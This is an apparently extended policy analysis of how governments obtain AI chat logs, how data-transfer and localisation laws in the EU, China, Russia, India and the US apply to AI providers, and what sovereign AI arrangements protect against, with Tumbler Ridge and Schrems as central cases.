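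Anthropic received far fewer requests. Its report for the second half of 2025 lists 2 requests for content, both of which it answered, and 20 for account details, of which it answered 7. It had received none in the previous six months. In July 2026, the latest report on its website still covered 2025.

These numbers don't show which countries made the requests, where the users lived or where the data was. American law lets companies publish the number of national security requests they receive only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for 2024. Either company might have received none. The ranges do suggest that intelligence agencies weren't using directives to these two companies to collect chats from huge numbers of accounts.

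Governments can also get conversations from sources other than the AI company. Police may find them on a suspect's phone or ask the employer that runs the account. If a business uses a model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, the cloud company may hold the data and would count any request for it in its own reports.

### Tumbler Ridge and data held abroad

Market states often face the reverse problem, because a foreign company controls the evidence they need. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its staff reviewed alarming conversations, but it had not told the police. She continued to use ChatGPT through a second account.

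After the attack, OpenAI contacted Canada's federal police and gave them information. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa later that month and asked the company to change when it alerts the police and to recheck accounts it had already flagged. OpenAI agreed to refer more cases and to set up a direct contact with the federal police. In the spring, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the account.

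Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, had asked for changes without having seen the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. In September, seven months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the American magazine Mother Jones published details of them, including the chatbot's alleged description of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. Solomon's office admitted that he had not known of these exchanges, according to *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions* (Karadeglija, 2026).

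British Columbia's government asked OpenAI for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history and was refused. On 21 September it announced a negligence suit in San Francisco (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that managers overruled the team. No court has yet tested this claim. Niki Sharma, then the attorney general, said the province had sued in California because the company had made its decision there. She also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

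British Columbia's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation. OpenAI challenged the order in the province's Supreme Court in October, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that OpenAI, Clearview AI and Facebook have all contested the jurisdiction of Canadian privacy regulators.

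Meanwhile, in California, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where witnesses and records would be easier to compel. OpenAI was therefore resisting disclosure to a Canadian authority while arguing that Canada was the better place to gather evidence, although a company can consistently accept a country's courts for a damages claim and dispute a regulator's order there.

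The American court has so far given the Canadians more than any Canadian authority has. On 3 December, Judge Corley ordered most of the chat logs in the court file made public on 8 December, but she withheld conversations with advice on making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued that British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation justified secrecy, but the police had not asked for it and the province opposed it. An American judge would face a much harder decision if a foreign government, such as Germany's, objected to disclosure.

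An agreement under the CLOUD Act would have helped the Canadian police more than the politicians. Such agreements lift the American ban on providers giving content directly to the other country's investigators, who can then send an order to the provider instead of waiting months for the US Justice Department to process a treaty request. The orders must concern serious crime and can't target Americans or people in the United States. British agencies made more than 20,000 requests in the first two years of Britain's agreement, mostly for live interception, while American agencies made only 63 to British providers. The numbers differ because the large providers are based in the United States.

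Canada has been negotiating an agreement since 2022, but it was not in force when the shooting happened. The agreement would not have covered a privacy regulator's inquiry or a minister's questions. It also would not have prevented the attack on its own, because the police can't request data from an account they don't know about. To address this, Canada could require AI companies to report credible threats, but they would probably have to examine more private conversations, and many of the people they reported would be harmless.

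### Encryption, sealed hardware and deletion

If laws conflict, a provider can avoid the problem by having nothing readable to hand over. When Signal, an encrypted messaging service, received a US grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could supply only when an account was created and when it last connected. Signal cannot read its users' messages because only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. A chatbot is itself the recipient, so it has to decrypt the prompt to answer it.

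Some providers let a business encrypt its stored chats with a key that the business controls. The provider's software needs this key to open a conversation, and the business can withdraw it at any time. After withdrawal, an American warrant would yield only encrypted records. But while the service is running, the provider can read what it processes, and any copy it keeps separately for abuse monitoring may use another key.

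A government can also try to get around encryption. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to give it access to customers' encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the strongest form of backup encryption from British users.

**Confidential computing** is meant to keep the provider from reading a prompt even while the model is processing it. The user's device checks a report of what software the server is running, signed with a key built into the server's chip, and sends the prompt only if the software is a trusted version. The processor then decrypts the prompt inside a protected area of memory that the machine's administrators can't normally read. Apple has used a similar design for its AI features since 2024.

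Someone must still check that the trusted software doesn't save or forward the text, and the user must trust the chip maker, which is usually American. A government might order the provider to install different software. The change would be detectable if users' devices accept only versions published for outsiders to inspect, but not if the provider can quietly approve a new one. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the location of protected servers still matters, because the operator or the local police can enter the building.

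A provider with zero data retention has no old conversations to hand over, but a court or an intelligence agency may order it to start saving or copying messages from a particular account. Zero retention is also not normally available for Anthropic's most capable models. Deletion hinders legitimate investigations as well as illegitimate ones. If OpenAI had kept nothing, the families in Tumbler Ridge would have had no logs to use in court.

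Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a model process text that stays encrypted throughout, but it is still far too slow for large models. A user who wants to keep information from the provider's home state can combine the available methods, leave names out of prompts, or run an open-weight model on her own machine. In that last case, any government would have to seek the data from her.

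## Laws that restrict sending data abroad

Governments can't always stop a foreign state from demanding their people's data, so many control whether it leaves the country. The European Union allows transfers on certain conditions. China reviews large transfers in advance, and both China and Russia require companies to store some data domestically. The United States lets companies send most data anywhere but restricts bulk transfers to six countries that it regards as adversaries.

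### The EU's conditions for transfers

*Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) explains the two main ways companies can send personal data out of Europe under the GDPR. One is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data adequately. The EU's courts take this to mean protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Without such a decision, the sender needs other safeguards, usually the Commission's standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to respect European data rights.

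Suppose an insurer in Lisbon buys a chatbot from an American company that stores business chats in Virginia. Its staff paste in claimants' letters, which contain names and injuries, so these prompts send personal data abroad. If the provider has joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, an adequacy decision covers the transfers. If it hasn't, the insurer needs the standard contractual clauses and has to assess whether American law would let the provider comply with them. With a Chinese provider, the insurer would have to use the clauses or a similar safeguard, because the EU has no adequacy decision for China.

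Storing European users' chats in Frankfurt may not end data transfers, because European regulators also count remote access from abroad as a transfer. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was properly protected there. TikTok is contesting the fine. By the same reasoning, a transfer occurs when an engineer in San Francisco opens a European customer's chat.

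These conditions apply when one organisation sends data to another. The European Data Protection Board considers it a transfer when an Irish subsidiary passes a Spanish student's prompts to its American parent, but not when the student types directly into a foreign company's chatbot.

Removing names can take some data outside the rules. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data with the identifying details removed may no longer be personal data for a recipient who can't work out who it is about, according to the court's summary. Chat logs will often still be personal data, because the text itself can identify the user.

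### The Schrems judgments

The EU first declared American data protection adequate in 2000, for companies that joined a scheme called Safe Harbour. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how the agency collected data from American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the government could read it.

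His case reached the EU's highest court, which annulled the Safe Harbour decision in October 2015. The court objected that American authorities could get general access to people's communications and that Europeans had no legal remedy. The next year, the Commission replaced Safe Harbour with Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsperson in the State Department to look into Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

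In July 2020 the court annulled Privacy Shield too. It found that American surveillance law did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was neither independent enough nor able to bind the intelligence agencies. The court upheld the standard clauses, but a company that uses them must check the law of the destination country and stop sending data if the recipient can't comply with the clauses there.

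To get a third decision, President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. It limits American intelligence agencies to listed objectives and requires their collection to be proportionate. The attorney general also set up a Data Protection Review Court. A European who suspects American agencies of collecting her data unlawfully can complain through her national regulator. A US intelligence official examines the complaint first, and the complainant can then ask the court to review the outcome. The court can order the agencies to delete data, but the complainant never learns whether they had collected any. The Commission accepted these changes and adopted the Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

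### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not an independent tribunal, and that American agencies could collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior permission from a judge or an independent authority.

The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It noted that only the attorney general can remove the review court's judges, and only for a valid reason. It accepted that the executive had created the review court instead of Congress, because American safeguards need only be equivalent to European ones, not identical. On bulk collection, the General Court read the second Schrems judgment as requiring a review after the data is collected, which the review court provides.

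The General Court assessed the framework as it stood in 2023, as EU Law Analysis (2025) points out. This helped the Commission a good deal. The court cited oversight by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog, as a safeguard. But President Trump had dismissed some of its members in January 2025, leaving too few to conduct official business. A lawsuit over two of the dismissals was still ongoing in November 2026 (James, 2026, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

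Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. Two concern the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges and the court's creation by executive act. The other two concern bulk collection without prior authorisation and the president's power to secretly add new objectives for such collection. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

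The US Supreme Court gave the framework's opponents a new argument on 29 June 2026, when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the privacy promises of most companies in the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. The adequacy decision relies on the FTC 259 times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* by noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded. Schrems is preparing a new challenge. Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the framework in a letter titled *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*.

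US and EU officials say the framework is safe. Alex Greenstein, who runs it at the US Commerce Department, told a conference in November that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. He said few complaints reach the FTC because the company, an independent complaints body and an arbitrator can each try to resolve them first. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerns companies' conduct, not government surveillance.

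Klingvall's distinction is correct but only partly reassuring, because the review court's independence rests on an executive order and a regulation, which are easier to change than the act of Congress that protected the FTC's members. Pingen and Wahl (2025), in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, report that data protection groups share this worry and point out that Trump could revoke Biden's order at any time.

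Even if the appeal fails, the framework could still be struck down. Latombe's case depends on the facts of 2023, but the Court of Justice held in the first Schrems judgment that later changes count when a national court asks whether an adequacy decision is valid. In a new case from Schrems, the court could therefore consider the dismissals and the Slaughter ruling. Dvoretzky and colleagues see "at minimum, a reasonable possibility" that the court will strike the framework down and advise companies to plan for that.

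### What AI providers would have to change

AI companies that relied on the framework would first have to switch to the standard clauses. This would be a small step for many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, already include the clauses in their terms for business customers. Companies would also need to revise their privacy notices and help customers reassess American law.

The court's reasons would determine how much more they had to do. If it objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, the clauses would probably suffice, since European regulators and courts can enforce them. If it objected to surveillance, the clauses would have the same weakness as the framework, because a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency.

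European regulators would then expect technical protection. Encryption with keys kept in Europe would work for backups, but not for prompts, which must be decrypted for the model to process them. In its 2021 guidance on transfers, the European Data Protection Board said it could not think of an effective technical measure for a cloud provider that needs the data in readable form. Confidential computing may eventually provide one, but regulators have not accepted it as a general solution.

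The safest course would be to keep the whole service in Europe, including processing and staff as well as storage. OpenAI would have to stop keeping copies of ChatGPT Business prompts in the United States. Anthropic would have to store its direct business customers' data in Europe or move those customers to Amazon's or Google's cloud. Both companies would need staff in Europe to investigate abuse and answer support requests, and they would have to offer free users the regional processing that they now sell to large companies. Even then, an American parent company could face an order to hand over data held in Frankfurt, so some regulators might not be satisfied.

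European users would be unlikely to lose access to chatbots immediately. After the 2020 judgment, the Irish regulator took almost three years to fine Meta €1.2 billion and order it to suspend Facebook's transfers. The regulator gave Meta five months to comply, and the new framework took effect before the deadline.

### Security reviews and local storage in China, Russia and India

Under Chinese law, operators of critical infrastructure must store personal information in China, as must companies that handle it in very large amounts. Since March 2024 a company has needed a security review by the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, in any of four cases:

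- It operates critical infrastructure.
- It wants to export "important" data, a category that officials define sector by sector.
- It has exported ordinary personal information on more than a million people since 1 January of that year.
- It has exported sensitive information, such as health records, on more than 10,000 people in the same period.

A company below these numbers can usually file a standard contract or get a certificate instead. A company that exports ordinary information on fewer than 100,000 people needs neither.

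Suppose a chain of clinics in Shanghai wants to summarise patients' notes with a model hosted in Singapore. If it relied on consent to use the notes, it would need each patient's separate consent to send them abroad. It would also need a standard contract or certificate, even for a few hundred patients. For more than 10,000 patients, it would have to pass the security review, in which officials look at the purpose of the transfer, the recipient and the recipient's local law. Using a Chinese model hosted in Shanghai would avoid these requirements, so the rules also favour domestic developers.

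China enforces these duties. In September 2025 police announced that they had penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' data to France without a review, contract or certificate. The rules are much looser for foreigners' data that passes through China. A company that collects information abroad, processes it in China and sends it back needs no review if it adds no Chinese personal information or important data.

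Russia has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia since September 2015. It blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for refusing, and a Moscow court fined WhatsApp 18 million roubles, roughly $300,000, in 2022. Companies could keep a second copy abroad if they recorded the data in Russia first. Since July 2025 the law has expressly forbidden them to collect the data in a foreign database. A chatbot that saves a Russian's name and home address straight to a server in Virginia breaks this rule, even if the server is secure.

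India has moved away from general localisation. A 2018 draft of its privacy law would have required a local copy of most personal data, but the act that parliament passed in 2023 lets data leave unless the government restricts transfers to the destination country. Rules issued in November 2025 also let the government name data that "significant" companies must keep in India, along with records of how that data moves. Most companies' duties are scheduled to start in May 2027. A large AI developer could be classed as significant, but Indians' chats may otherwise be sent abroad.

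Payment data is the main exception. In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store transaction records only in India, though companies may process the records abroad if they delete the foreign copy within about a day. A bank whose AI assistant keeps full payment records in its chat logs must therefore store those records in India.

### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The US Justice Department's rule protects against foreign intelligence services, not against companies that misuse customers' data. Lee Licata, who helped to run the programme, illustrates the risk with a 2023 experiment at Duke University. Researchers posing as foreign buyers paid American data brokers 12 to 32 cents per record for information on nearly 30,000 members of the armed forces, including home addresses and health conditions. The sales were legal, and Licata argues in *Closing the Front Door*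 (2026) that consent rules would have done little to prevent them, because the danger comes from combining thousands of records.

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) set out the final rule in January 2025. It targets China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, as TechTarget lists them, and also "covered persons", such as companies based in those countries and companies that they own. The limits apply to the amount of data involved over twelve months:

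| Data | Number of Americans that makes it "bulk" |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | More than 1,000 |
| Fingerprints, faces and other biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health | More than 10,000 |
| Personal finances | More than 10,000 |
| Combinations of identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 |

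Above these limits, an American company may not sell or license the data to a covered person. The company may give a covered person access through a services contract, a job or an investment only if it meets federal security requirements, and it may not give access to genomic or similar data at all. The rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data, according to Occidental College's guidance to staff. A chat log without names might therefore fall outside European transfer law but still count towards the American limits.

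Suppose an American telehealth company wants to use DeepSeek's API to summarise the visits of 50,000 patients. DeepSeek is a covered person because it is based in China, and the contract would give it bulk health data. The company would have to keep DeepSeek from seeing usable records, which is hardly possible when DeepSeek's model has to process them. The company could instead download DeepSeek's open weights and run them on its own servers, because DeepSeek would then have no access to the data.

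The rule also affects American developers. If one of them let a contractor in Beijing read conversations in which more than 10,000 Americans discussed their health, it would need the same protections. CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* reproduces an example from the regulation about a chatbot trained on Americans' sensitive data. If the chatbot can repeat that data when prompted, and its maker knows or should know this, selling a covered person access to it counts as selling the data. But the rule does not stop an American from typing her own symptoms into DeepSeek's app, which is one of the most obvious ways Americans' chats reach China.

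Every part of the rule has applied since 6 October 2025, according to the law firm White & Case (2026). But the government has done little to administer it. Licata writes that the programme has been largely inactive since the Justice Department published guidance in April 2025, and that the administration requested no money for it in its 2027 budget. The department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year. Licata helped to build the programme and so has an interest in it, but the lack of a budget request supports his account. Companies still have to take the rule seriously because wilful violations are crimes.

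### Foreign governments and local police

Supporters of data localisation usually claim that it stops foreign governments from accessing data, gives local authorities access, improves security and builds local industry.

The claim that local storage protects data from foreign governments is weak when a foreign company holds the data, as the CLOUD Act shows. Local storage can even make spying easier, because American law restricts the National Security Agency less when it collects data abroad. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the agency and its British counterpart had tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres. Local storage does stop foreign police from seizing the disks. For stronger protection, a government needs a provider that has no business in the other country, or encryption keys that the provider doesn't hold.

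Localisation gives local authorities much more control over data. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres in Guizhou province, run by a company that the provincial government owns. It moved the encryption keys to China too. Chinese police had needed the US government's help to get the contents of an account, but they could now apply within China. India's central bank also enforced its localisation rule for payments data, barring Mastercard from taking new customers in July 2021. It lifted the ban eleven months later, when it was satisfied with the company's storage.

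Even in these cases, storing data locally was not enough by itself. Chinese officials benefited because a local company ran the service and the encryption keys were also kept in China. The Reserve Bank of India could punish Mastercard because the company needed its permission to operate, and it could have used the same power to demand access to records stored in Singapore. Local storage is most useful to investigators when the provider is uncooperative or its home state forbids it to comply with their requests.

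### Security

A company's staff, software and encryption usually matter more to security than the country where it stores its data. The Duke researchers bought the records from American companies, so they did not need to break into a foreign server. The US rule addresses such sales by restricting who may receive data, which does more against this threat than requiring companies to store data at home.

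Data localisation can weaken a company's security. *The Effects of Data Localization on Cybersecurity* (2022), by Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo, examines the 14 groups of controls in a widely used international security standard and concludes that a strict ban on transfers would harm 13 of them. For example, security teams could not compare attacks across countries if they had to keep each country's logs separate. The paper is a legal and organisational analysis and does not measure whether localised companies suffer more breaches. Swire also advises a law firm with technology clients. Still, the example of the logs applies well to AI companies, which also look for misuse by comparing activity across countries.

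Keeping all copies of data in one country also exposes them to the same disaster. Ukrainian law prevented the government from moving its data to public clouds until February 2022, when parliament changed the law about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Ministries then copied their records to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft later reported that an early Russian missile strike had targeted a government data centre. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. A backup at a second site in South Korea would have saved those files, but Ukraine needed to keep copies beyond the reach of Russian missiles.

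### Local industry and the economic studies

A localisation law brings customers to local data centres, but these employ few people once they are built. Apple's billion-dollar centre in North Carolina created about 50 full-time jobs when it opened. China offers better evidence for the economic benefits of localisation, because it has large cloud companies of its own. However, it also makes foreign cloud companies work through local partners, so its data laws alone don't explain the growth of its domestic companies.

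The main economic studies find that restrictions on sending data abroad cost more than they bring in. The studies used different methods, and their funders had different interests.

*The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, 2014) estimated how data rules reduce productivity in each industry and put the results into a model of world trade. It calculated that rules then proposed or in force would lower output by 0.1% in India, 0.4% in the EU, 1.1% in China and 1.7% in Vietnam. Requiring local storage in every sector would raise the losses to 0.8% in India and 1.1% in the EU. The European scenario also includes the cost of complying with what became the GDPR, so it does not measure the effect of localisation alone. The study came from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade and gets its base funding from a Swedish free-enterprise foundation.

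In *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (2021), Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington scored countries' data restrictions and compared the scores with later economic results. Over five years, a one-point rise in a country's score was associated with a 7% fall in trade volume, a 2.9% fall in productivity and a 1.5% rise in prices in industries that depend on data. Countries that restrict data often restrict other business too, so the comparison can't show that data rules caused the whole difference. The foundation's donors include large American technology companies.

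The OECD is funded by its mostly rich member governments and is further from the industry. Its paper *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures* counts 100 such measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds combined a duty to store data locally with a ban on sending it abroad. Cloud, payment and air travel companies told the researchers that the measures raised costs and the risk of fraud, though companies have a reason to complain about rules they dislike.

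*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), a joint study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, is the most useful because it counts a benefit of regulation as well as the cost. It assumes that people buy more online from abroad when they trust that the law protects their data. In its simulations, world output falls by about 5% if every country closes its borders to data, falls by nearly 1% if every country drops its rules, and rises by almost 2% if every country lets data flow with safeguards. These results support conditional transfers like the EU's over either extreme, but they depend heavily on the assumed value of trust.

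None of these studies measured AI services, whose costs differ. A million conversations of ten kilobytes each would fit on a cheap memory stick, so a duty to store them locally costs a large provider little beyond the work of separating them. A duty to run the model locally costs far more, because it requires scarce chips in every country. A small country that imposed the second duty might lose access to the newest models or wait months for them, as some customers who choose a fixed region already do.

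### Users who are safer with their data abroad

Some people are in more danger from their own government than from any other. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the censors' instructions for covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo's business in China gave the authorities information that helped identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. When Yahoo later expanded in Vietnam, it ran its services for the country from Singapore to make it harder for the Vietnamese government to demand users' data.

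Chatbot logs can be even more revealing than emails. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality may ask a chatbot whether to tell his sister, or an activist may ask it to improve a leaflet. If the logs are in another country, the police need the provider's cooperation or a foreign government's help, and either can refuse. Storing logs abroad therefore makes it harder for the police to search for everyone who asked about a protest, though it doesn't protect someone whose phone they have seized.

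Supporters of localisation reply that foreign storage leaves users without a remedy. This concern is reasonable, particularly for users outside Europe. The Data Protection Review Court hears complaints only from countries that the US attorney general has designated. These include the EU's members and Britain but not Kenya, so a Kenyan whose chats American agencies collect can't use it. The US Supreme Court also held in 1990 that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not protect a foreigner's property in Mexico. If the provider itself misuses a Kenyan user's chats, she may have to sue in California, which few Kenyans could afford.

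Storing a Kenyan user's chats in Kenya would not give her a legal remedy against an AI company. She needs a law that covers the company, a local court that will hear her case and assets that the court can seize. The GDPR lets Europeans sue in the country where they live, wherever the company keeps their data. Kenya could give its people the same right and require large providers to keep a representative in the country, without requiring them to move any chats there.

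However, governments can threaten a company's local staff. In September 2021, Russian officials threatened to prosecute Google's employees in Moscow unless the company removed an opposition voting app, and Google removed it. A government that can jail a company's employees may be able to force the company to comply even if its servers are abroad. The reply about remedies is therefore most persuasive in countries with independent courts, where dissidents also have the least to fear from local storage. In countries without such courts, localisation gives the police access to users' chats without giving users a remedy they can enforce.

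### Which data to keep at home

Localisation works best for records that a government already supervises and may need at short notice, such as payments, land titles and tax files. Officials know what these records contain, local organisations can run the systems and hold the encryption keys, and the public expects the state to have access. Even these records need an encrypted copy abroad if war or a large disaster is a realistic threat. For payments, requiring a local copy would give the regulator most of what it needs and still let banks use foreign AI models.

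Storing hospital records locally, under a local operator, can protect patients from foreign demands for their data and keep the records available if a foreign provider withdraws. But a ban on processing the records abroad could prevent doctors from using the best AI models, so a health ministry might require the permanent record to stay in the country while allowing foreign providers to process the data if they retain none of it. A ban on transfers to hostile states is justified for genomes, which a foreign intelligence service can use for decades, and for data on soldiers' movements, which it can use to aim a missile.

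There is little reason to require that ordinary people's chats be stored in their own country. Local storage would not stop the US government from obtaining chats held by an American company, and it would make it easier for users' own police to obtain what is, for many, the most candid record they have ever made. Conditions on transfers and short retention limits protect these users better, and a provider could let them choose the storage region, as large companies already do.

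## National models, local data centres and open weights

Storing data within a country doesn't give its government control over the model that processes the data. Many governments are therefore paying for sovereign AI, meaning models, computing power or cloud services that foreign governments and companies cannot withdraw. By 2026 sovereign AI was a budget item in most G20 countries, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

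Technology companies encourage this spending and profit from it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris conference in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made data centres full of its chips, in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) warns that the sellers may define sovereignty on their own terms.

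### What each option protects against

A foreign state may be able to withdraw a model, read the data that users give the model, set the rules for what it will and won't do, or stop the supply of chips. The state can often do this through a company under its jurisdiction. The table shows which of these powers each form of sovereign AI removes.

| Option | Withdraw the model | Read the data | Set the rules | Stop the supply of chips |
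|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model in a local data centre (ChatGPT with European residency) | Not removed | Not removed while the developer can open the data | Not removed | Not removed |
| Foreign-owned sovereign cloud (Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud) | Removed only for models the customer controls | Partly removed: local staff, but a foreign parent | Removed only for models the customer controls | Not removed |
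| Foreign model on a locally run cloud (OpenAI for Germany) | Not removed | Mostly removed, if only the local operator has access | Not removed | Not removed |
| Foreign-built campus (UAE) | Not removed | Not removed where American companies run the servers | Not removed; the host accepts extra conditions | Not removed |
| Domestic developer (Mistral) | Removed | Mostly removed, though business abroad exposes it to foreign orders | Removed | Not removed |
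| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Removed for the downloaded version | Removed | Mostly removed: the user can retrain it, but starts from the maker's choices | Not removed |

None of these options removes American power over chips, because almost every country buys its AI chips from American companies. But a chip ban works slowly because installed chips keep running for years, while a developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. A country that fears suddenly losing access to AI therefore gains most from a domestic developer or a downloaded model.

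### Foreign models on local servers

OpenAI offers governments local access to its models through its OpenAI for Countries programme, which had 18 initiatives under way in June 2026. About half involve building data centres. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that partner countries can adapt the models to local languages but can't inspect or modify the underlying system. OpenAI argues that most countries could not realistically own a leading model. The company can also drop a project for its own reasons, as it did when it shelved a planned British data centre programme in 2026.

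American cloud companies offer more protection through sovereign clouds, which come in three forms. In the simplest, the American company runs the cloud but adds controls, such as letting customers hold their own encryption keys. In the second, a local company runs a cloud built with American technology. France has two of these. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. The third form, mostly for defence and intelligence agencies, has no connection to the American company's network.

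In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for the public sector that they planned to launch in 2026. Under the plan, SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud runs OpenAI's models in German data centres, using Microsoft's cloud technology. If only Delos can access officials' chats, OpenAI has little to hand over in response to an American warrant. But SAP does much of its business in the United States, so an American court could order it to produce the chats. A US order like the one of June 2026 could also stop OpenAI from supplying the models.

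Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. The cloud is physically separate from Amazon's other data centres, and only staff living in the EU operate it. Amazon has designed it to keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the company, which would help a ministry that runs an open-weight model there. But Amazon owns the cloud through German subsidiaries, so an American court could probably order Amazon to hand over the subsidiaries' records. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore consider its legal protection narrower than that of the partner-run clouds.

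A disconnected cloud gives the strongest protection of the three because the American company can neither see the data nor switch off the service remotely. But it is expensive, and its software and models become outdated unless someone brings in new versions. Meinhardt and colleagues add that some supposedly disconnected systems may still depend on their suppliers.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the first large part, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. In return for American chips, the UAE has accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

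The UAE physically controls the campus and could cut off its power. American companies with billions of dollars of equipment there also have a reason to stay on good terms with the Emirati government. But the United States can refuse to supply the next generation of chips, which gives it influence over Emirati policy for as long as the campus needs new ones.

Yew and colleagues compare such arrangements to the 20th-century concessions that gave Western oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. The comparison shows how a host can lose control of an industry on its own soil, but it fits nationalisation less well. A government that seized an AI campus would get chips that age within a few years and perhaps no usable model, whereas governments that nationalised their oil fields still had the oil.

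Most national projects have similar dependencies. About 70% of the projects in the Center for a New American Security's index of sovereign AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the index.

### National developers

A domestic developer answers to its own government, so no foreign state can directly order it to withdraw a model. It can also give the model local knowledge and values. Yew and colleagues report that South Koreans objected when OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed territory. The answer prompted efforts to build Korean models that reflect the Korean position. India's Sarvam trains its models on Indian languages and serves people whom American developers have often neglected.

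Keeping up with the frontier is much harder. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown by a factor of 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, the cost rises about 43-fold in three years. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, while Colossus 2 in Memphis already has about 550,000.

Roughly every eight months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, so a determined state can build something like last year's model for much less than it originally cost. Such a model would be good enough to translate letters or answer questions about benefits, but it might not be good enough to defend a power grid against attackers who use this year's model.

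Mistral is the most developed example of a national AI company outside the United States and China. It protects French users from an American order to withdraw its models, but its Nvidia chips and its American business still give the United States some power over the company.

### Where the computing power is, who owns it and who makes the chips

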